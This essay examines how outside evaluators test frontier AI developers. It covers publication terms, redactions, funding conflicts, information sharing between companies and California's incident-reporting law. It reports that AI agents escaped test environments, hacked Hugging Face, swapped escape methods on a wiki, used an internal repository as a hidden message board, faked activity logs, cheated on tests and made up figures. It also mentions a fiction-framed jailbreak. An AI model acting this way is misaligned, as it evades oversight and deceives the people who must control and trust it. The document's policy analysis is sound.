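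When testers need a developer's consent, the developer helps set the questions. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages in the run-up to July's attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 700 of them joined it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and to a period that OpenAI had defined, June 26 to July 13. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope. The investigators could explain what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had missed warnings during training or whether its repairs would work.

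In November 2025 OpenAI published sample confidentiality clauses from its contracts with testers. The clauses required testers to keep secret their own work product, anything an unreleased model had produced, and the terms of the contract. Testers could use their work for noncommercial research but needed written approval before publishing it. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Secrecy about the contract is the most damaging of these terms because it prevents testers from telling readers why a report lacks detail.

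Even if no contract clause restricts what a tester can report, a tester who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. So does an unpaid tester who needs access again next year. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies".

### What METR could publish

METR explained its June terms in a footnote. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and would not involve approving conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

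In the report that OpenAI approved, METR said it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI allowed criticism in one report, but weaker evidence that testers can report freely under the arrangement, because the public never sees reports that a company blocks. METR's main conclusion was also reassuring, since it did not think the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

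A month earlier, OpenAI had accepted looser terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was assessing whether agents inside these companies could start running on their own without permission. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

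METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this design. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its facts, so one that disliked its private report could have disappeared from the public one. The public report names four participants, and readers cannot know whether others withdrew. METR flagged redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out a number of interesting details without flagging them. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is good editing, but it would bias the report if METR kept flattering claims of the same quality.

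The Hugging Face investigation in August was somewhere between the two. OpenAI first planned two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. The investigators received the fullest set of transcripts only on the third visit. OpenAI had no duty to provide this additional evidence in response to their criticism.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators negotiated wording to describe what OpenAI removed, and kept the right to outline the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had otherwise redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

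The investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading OpenAI's comments. In June, by contrast, METR could write that its tone had not changed. Emphasis matters a great deal in a long technical document because most people will read only the opening. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They admit that this affected their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Their concern is reasonable, but it can lead investigators to soften a report even when the company hasn't asked them to.

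OpenAI released its own technical report on the incident in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The report drew partly on the outsiders' work, but they did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### The evaluators' letter and the October talks

Evaluators tried to settle such matters in advance with their open letter of September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so some of them were setting out the terms on which they hoped to work. They asked for five things:

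1. evaluators who are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find;
2. several evaluation organisations at each company, free to publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff;
3. openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with direct communication to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security;
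4. protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding;
5. access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

Faculty, which Anthropic chose as its first partner on the day of the letter, is a subsidiary of Accenture. Under the condition about other business, any significant work that Accenture does with Anthropic besides evaluation would count against Faculty.

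Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed the principle of free publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI wrote of "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking this control as late as October 5. One of them said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

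Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

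These replies don't fully contradict the sources. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI did in its 2025 sample clauses, the evaluator would need consent to publish most of the report. How the contract defines confidential information therefore matters more than whether anyone calls the arrangement editorial control.

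Anthropic's probation for new firms has a security rationale, since a new partner may not know which details are sensitive. But firms hoping to get off probation also have the strongest reason to please Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### The terms of November

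The agreements OpenAI announced in November give testers more freedom to publish than the June terms did. Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

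Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. They reverse the old clause that kept the contract secret. The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable will be harder to enforce, since the evidence for an embarrassing finding is usually also confidential. OpenAI could keep to the terms, leave the conclusion in and remove all the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment left readers with much the same problem.

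Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the critical interests listed in the open letter. And Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The second restriction is more serious because it applies whatever the results are, and outsiders can't test internal models themselves. Transluce will still be able to publish which access requests OpenAI granted and refused. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

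Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Different tasks justify different access, but they don't obviously justify different rights to publish. Because the terms differ, readers now have to check each agreement to know what a missing result means.

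### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, while still negotiating with its assessors, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to thezvi.

OpenAI accused the researchers it dismissed of a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR,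 and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI rejected that account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Outsiders can't judge what the three shared or whether the rules forbade it, and a company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle its secrets. The dismissals could affect outside testing whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably share less than they permit, and an evaluator will then never hear about a document she should have requested.

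The open letter's signatories asked for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but their condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. Before an evaluation starts, companies could set out in writing what employees may tell the evaluators and promise not to retaliate against anyone for sharing it. Anthropic's rule that staff may treat METR's team much like colleagues comes close to setting out what employees may say.

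### Who pays the evaluators

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but does accept access to models and free tokens. The three Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of free credits on OpenAI's systems for one investigation, an amount equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and workspace.

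Other evaluators accept fees. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that never depends on their results, though some decline it. Accenture has far more money at stake in its partnership with Anthropic than a non-profit gives up by refusing a fee.

Evaluators who refuse AI companies' money need other funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and found that many had grown with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

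He is concerned with structure and public trust, and does not show that a donor changed a finding. Donors' interests could also bias findings in either direction. A donor who holds shares in a developer gains if its models look safe, while one who fears AI may prefer alarming results. And evaluators from these circles have published serious criticism of companies that gave them access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Such criticism doesn't rule out bias, but it is hard to square with the idea that these organisations simply approve whatever they see.

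Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a stronger criticism of the rules on conflicts of interest in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist in AEF-1, the forum's own standard, includes a question about whether anyone on the team works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. To its credit, METR disclosed the job talks itself, but a standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering such information. Removing anyone in job talks with the developer from the team would be a small burden.

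Investors create a similar problem. Anthropic invested in the evaluator Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but would not prevent the work. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

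The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company neither picks nor pays its own auditor, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

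The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system received a randomly assigned auditor, who got a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

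The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

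The comparison best fits the auditors under the White House accord, because the companies can pick, pay and replace them, as Gujarat's plants could with theirs. It fits METR less well, since METR already refuses fees. But a company can also reward a compliant evaluator by inviting it back, and an evaluator assigned by lot would have less reason to worry about losing the next invitation.

Some of the conditions that made the Gujarat experiment work are missing from AI testing. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and a second engineer could repeat the measurement. Nobody has set a legal limit for deception by a model, and a second team can repeat a test only if the developer gives it access and has kept the same version of the model. AI testers are also less interchangeable than auditors who measure smoke. SecureBio couldn't replace Goodfire in a study of a model's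 internal workings, for example, so any lottery would have to take place within each specialty, sometimes between two or three candidates.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could make plants accept their assigned auditor and punish them for what the auditor found. That is partly why honest reports led to cleaner air. The experiment also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much any single change would achieve. Developers who wanted to copy it voluntarily could pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose evaluators at random, but any developer could withdraw after a bad report. They could more easily copy the repeat measurements, by letting a second evaluator redo a random sample of the first one's tests. I expect this would matter most for evaluators who accept fees, since the other pressures on them are strongest.

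### Keeping secrets without hiding findings

Developers have sound reasons for some secrecy, and METR considers it "very reasonable" for them to check that reports don't accidentally release sensitive intellectual property. Secrecy can also let investigators learn more, since OpenAI would probably not have given them a thousand unredacted transcripts if they could have published them all. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property may be just what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

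Testers have secrets to protect too, such as their test questions and which files they open. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust a result if the developer could watch the evaluation.

Most of the conflict is over evidence, so a fair rule would let companies redact evidence but never conclusions. Apollo's terms are close to this. An evaluator could also write down its conclusions before the company sees the draft and publish them unchanged, with a note on anything the company later proved wrong. Companies could still correct errors, but readers would be able to see whether a company's review had changed the report's emphasis.

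Disputed redactions need a judge, who could be an outsider bound to confidentiality and acceptable to both sides. This person would read the passage and decide whether it contains a real secret. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but belongs to the same organisation. Secrets also lose value with age, so companies could agree to restore redacted passages after a fixed period unless they showed that the passages still contained a secret. One of OpenAI's sample clauses from 2025 ended the duty of confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

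Announcing an evaluation in advance guards against reports that never appear. Apollo and Transluce published their topics, terms and timetables before starting work, so people will notice if no report follows. This is a considerable improvement on METR's spring pilot, which offered the option of withdrawing silently. SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian innovation ministry, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, for others to repeat it.

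None of this stops a company from leaving an evaluator out next time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which deal with evaluators who might leave for a job at the company. The company's power to end the relationship is harder to limit. A developer could promise an evaluator several years of access and agree to end it early only if someone outside the company finds a breach of security. The evaluator could then publish a damaging report in the first year and keep its access in the second.

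## Whether findings reach other companies, governments and the public

An evaluator's right to publish covers only the evaluator's own findings. A developer's own staff find many of the faults in restricted-access systems, and users report others. The developer largely decides who else hears about these faults, even though other companies may be running models with the same faults and officials may be able to limit the harm.

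### What companies tell one another

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023. Its members did not agree on how to share information until March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that they first worked with their lawyers for about a year on what the scheme should cover. All members signed, and by May 2026 the signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary, so it gives members a safe way to share information but apparently no duty to do so.

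The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that members exchange:

1. weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
2. threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model;
3. worrying capabilities, including those related to weapons, hacking and acting autonomously.

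Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for instance to design tests or look for the same weakness in their own systems. The scheme does not clearly cover findings such as a chatbot's bias against some job applicants.

Little is known about how members of the Frontier Model Forum use its information-sharing agreement. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this had helped them improve their models. It gave no numbers and no example of a company fixing a fault after a rival's warning. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or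 how the Forum enforces it.

The best-documented sharing between companies concerns distillation, or copying a model through its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share signs of Chinese competitors doing this, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, and OpenAI has confirmed that it takes part. The companies have a safety reason to cooperate, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. They also have a commercial reason, since US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. They have no such commercial reason to warn a rival about a jailbreak.

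The Forum's membership is also narrow. xAI signed the White House accord but was not a member in May 2026, and neither was Mistral or any Chinese developer. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with other frontier companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Such a body could eventually take over this work.

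### Who would hear about a jailbreak

Suppose the researcher who disguises a question about weapons as fiction gets dangerous instructions from an OpenAI model. The same story may well work on Claude, Gemini or Grok, because developers train their models to refuse in broadly similar ways.

A researcher who breaks OpenAI's usage policy to find a flaw may not tell anyone about it. Stanford HAI notes that unclear rules on when and how to disclose flaws may deter researchers from reporting them. If she does report it, OpenAI can repair its own model. For an ordinary software flaw, a company can also issue a CVE identifier, which lists the flaw in a public catalogue that the software's users can check. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on these identifiers and directs people to separate channels for safety problems. Other companies, governments and the public would then learn of a jailbreak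 only if someone chose to tell them.

| Who | Would they learn of the jailbreak? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if the researcher reports it |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Only if OpenAI shares it through the Forum, or the researcher tells them |
| xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Only if the researcher tells them, or the Forum's trial includes them |
| CAISI | Only if OpenAI passes it on, or CAISI's own testers find it |
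| California | No duty to report, because the jailbreak has hurt nobody |
| The public | Only if OpenAI or the researcher publishes it |

The researcher could write to the other companies herself, but to be sure that their models have the fault, she would have to try the story on each of them, breaking several more usage policies.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had early signs of the problem. From May 24 its agents posted thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where they swapped methods of escaping their isolated environments, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On June 21, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, someone on OpenAI's network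 began browsing the site, and the posts stopped the next day.

The agreement's third category covers autonomous behaviour, and a warning through the Forum in June would have given Anthropic and Meta a reason to check their own agents. Nobody outside the Forum knows whether OpenAI sent one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta announced their breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. This suggests that news of one company's failure can prompt others to look for their own failures, or at least to admit to them.

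### Flaw reports and a body to pass them on

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes ways to make the sharing of findings less dependent on goodwill, starting with a standard flaw report, a structured account of what went wrong. For a jailbreak that uses a story to get around an OpenAI model's safeguards, a useful report would name the model and version, give the wording of the story, and record how often it worked and which other systems might be vulnerable. OpenAI's staff could then reproduce the fault without a long exchange of emails.

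Next, each developer would run a programme to receive such reports. Bug bounties have mostly covered security faults, but some now cover more. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts cases in which its systems act harmfully or expose sensitive information, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches a public Safety Bug Bounty programme*. Because a company's programme covers only that company, the proposal also includes a coordinating body to pass on flaws that affect several developers. A researcher who found such a flaw in an OpenAI system would report it once, and the body would alert Anthropic, Google and xAI, even if OpenAI did not want it to.

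Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a flaw in another maker's software report it privately to that maker, and a security program manager coordinates the disclosure. This practice is harder to apply to AI models. A maker can usually fix a software flaw with a patch, but retraining a model to resist one attack may leave it open to a slightly different one. A body that coordinated reports between AI developers would also hold a collection of working attacks, which would make it a target for hackers. It would have to decide whether to alert developers such as DeepSeek, which publish their weights and can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

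Nor would it help much with models that stay inside a company, unless embedded evaluators had contracts that let them file reports.

### Why California received no report of the breach

Governments learn of faults partly through testing by agreement, as CAISI does, and partly through incident reports. Unlike the exchanges within the Forum, an incident report goes one way, from company to authority, and a specific event triggers it. California's SB 53 created such a duty for frontier developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of incident:

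1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

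The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the first three kinds do not apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through the conditions of the fourth. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to finish their task. (They wrote in July. Investigators reported in August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue.)

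The exception for tests in California's AI law probably does not cover OpenAI's evaluation. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had set out to measure hacking in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports instead that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Agents that break into a company to steal the answers to a test are alarming, but Arnold and Llerena considered this far removed from an event that kills dozens of people. A report is due only if every condition holds, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it owed none. Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services agreed, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The later disclosures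 by Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

This threshold defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because a company must know that an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before it has to tell anyone, but officials need the report to work out whether it does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. California set a much higher bar, although its reports need only include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt, accept a brief notice while the company is still dealing with the incident, and give officials the power to ask for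 more information.

Even if OpenAI had reported the breach, the information might not have gone beyond the state government. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law does not provide a way to share them with other developers. From 2027, the public will get an anonymous, aggregated annual summary.

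The 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, which can come late. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health services portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI found out on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A shorter deadline would not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI found out. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such monitoring would address late discovery more directly than a shorter deadline.

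### The employees' letter and the disclosures of 2026

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about information their employers had not disclosed. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their argument that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, only weak obligations to inform governments, and none to inform civil society. The signatories did not believe that every company would share such information voluntarily. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that employees already had an anonymous hotline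 and that the company had to keep its technology from malicious actors.

Some events in 2026 count against the letter's pessimism. OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face breach although no law required it to. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on September 16 the company disclosed six more incidents and a procedure for future ones. Any employee can flag a case and, if colleagues overrule them, appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish clear cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations take longer, with no stated limit.

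The contents were often unflattering. One model searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for leaked access keys, and then made up earnings figures it could not find. In a later account of an agent that escaped during training on September 20, OpenAI admitted that it had taken about two and a half hours to stop the run, although a monitor had raised the alarm within 15 minutes.

But few of these disclosures were unprompted. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI named its models as the source. OpenAI published nothing about the German wiki until September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective released some 17,000 of the agents' posts, which they had reconstructed from the site's edit history. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment as a research matter and that the event was similar to others it had shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after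 report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it faced criticism over Hugging Face. Both accounts may be true. The new procedure followed less than two weeks after the researchers' report.

Disclosure also remained slow and incomplete. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI revealed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" that had taken it months to discover or disclose. When California sued the company on November 16, the state alleged that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If those numbers are right, OpenAI told investigators of about three times as many incidents as it had disclosed voluntarily. No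 court has tested the figure of 80, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Independent researchers could expose the wiki posts only because the agents had left them on a public site. OpenAI's agents also used one of the company's internal software repositories as a message board, and no outsider could have found that.

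The letter's signatories claimed only that not all companies could be relied on, and the record supports that claim. OpenAI looks worst partly because it has published the most. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not show that their models had behaved well.

### Reasons for keeping a finding private

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publishing a jailbreak and to leave out its exact wording, but not to keep the finding from other developers, who need that wording to test their own models. Companies can share it privately through the Forum, which already handles material too sensitive to release.

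Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold findings, because a company can usually describe what a model did without revealing how it built the model. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, if they describe and justify the redaction. The employees who wrote the 2024 letter accepted that people raising concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

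OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents misused their websites, and it lets each decide whether to disclose the misuse, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. Several asked for confidentiality. An organisation may need time to close a security hole, but OpenAI could describe what its agents did without naming the site.

Competition law, which also raises doubts about the White House accord, is a more serious obstacle. The Forum limits members to sharing information on listed topics for listed uses, and says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. As a result, members have no channel for reporting other kinds of fault. A coordinating body like the one Longpre and co-authors proposed might lower the antitrust risk, because companies would send reports to a third party instead of talking to one another, and a description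 of a jailbreak gives them little help in fixing prices or release dates.

Companies also fear that what they share will be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members expect penalties or lawsuits, and recommends that taking part in an exchange should not in itself trigger a duty to report. That is sensible for near-misses, as long as a company can't avoid reporting a serious incident by telling its rivals first. Arnold and Llerena instead argue that voluntary reporting brings the most scrutiny to the companies that disclose most. A duty that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent. Lawmakers could also be more lenient about incidents that companies report promptly than about those they hide, without excusing any negligence behind the reported incidents.

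## What could lead companies to commit to more

A company that discloses more than its rivals attracts more scrutiny. Similarly, a company that opens a system to outside testers pays the whole cost, while the rest of the industry gains some of the resulting public trust. This can stop companies from committing to tests that would benefit all of them, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

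### An illustration with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to open a restricted-access system to outside testers. A company that opens its system loses 3 points through staff time, security and the risk of leaks. Both companies gain 2 points in public trust for each system opened.

| | B opens | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
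| A stays closed | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to open their systems to independent testing. If B stays closed, A loses 1 by opening and nothing by staying closed. If B opens, A gains 1 by opening and 2 by staying closed. Either way, A is better off by 1 if it stays closed. The same is true of B, so neither opens, and both miss the gain of 1 they would get if both opened.

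Now suppose a customer or a government gives 1.5 to any company that opens. A then gains 0.5 by opening alone, and 2.5 instead of 2 if B opens too, so opening is the better choice either way. Any private reward above 1 has this effect. In general, a company gains by opening when

t + r + p > c

where t is the trust its own opening earns it, r is any reward for opening, p is any penalty it avoids by opening, and c is the cost. In the example t is 2 and c is 3, so r and p together must exceed 1, or c must fall below 2. Joint action is a different kind of remedy, because two companies that decide together are choosing between 1 each and 0 each.

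The example depends on trust spreading evenly across the industry. This was roughly true of the chemical industry in the 1980s. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that most of the public did not distinguish between one chemical company and the industry as a whole. AI companies are better known individually, so a developer may keep more of the trust it earns. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, which suggests it thought the benefits to itself outweighed the drawbacks.

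### Signing together at a government's invitation

Governments have relied on joint signing more than on any other incentive, at the White House in 2023 and 2026 and in Seoul in 2024. An invitation to sign gives each company some assurance that its rivals will take on the same burdens, and makes it obvious who refused. It can also set a deadline. The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the summit, reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all just published or updated their frameworks. A public deadline can evidently get companies to produce documents, although Mistral missed this one.

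An invitation from a president also carries some pressure. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute think tank, called the first White House agreement "anything but voluntary". They assumed that officials had offered concessions to companies that signed and perhaps threatened those that refused, but gave no example of either. Even if they are right, such pressure can secure only the commitments the government wants, and in September 2026 the administration was content to let companies choose their own auditors.

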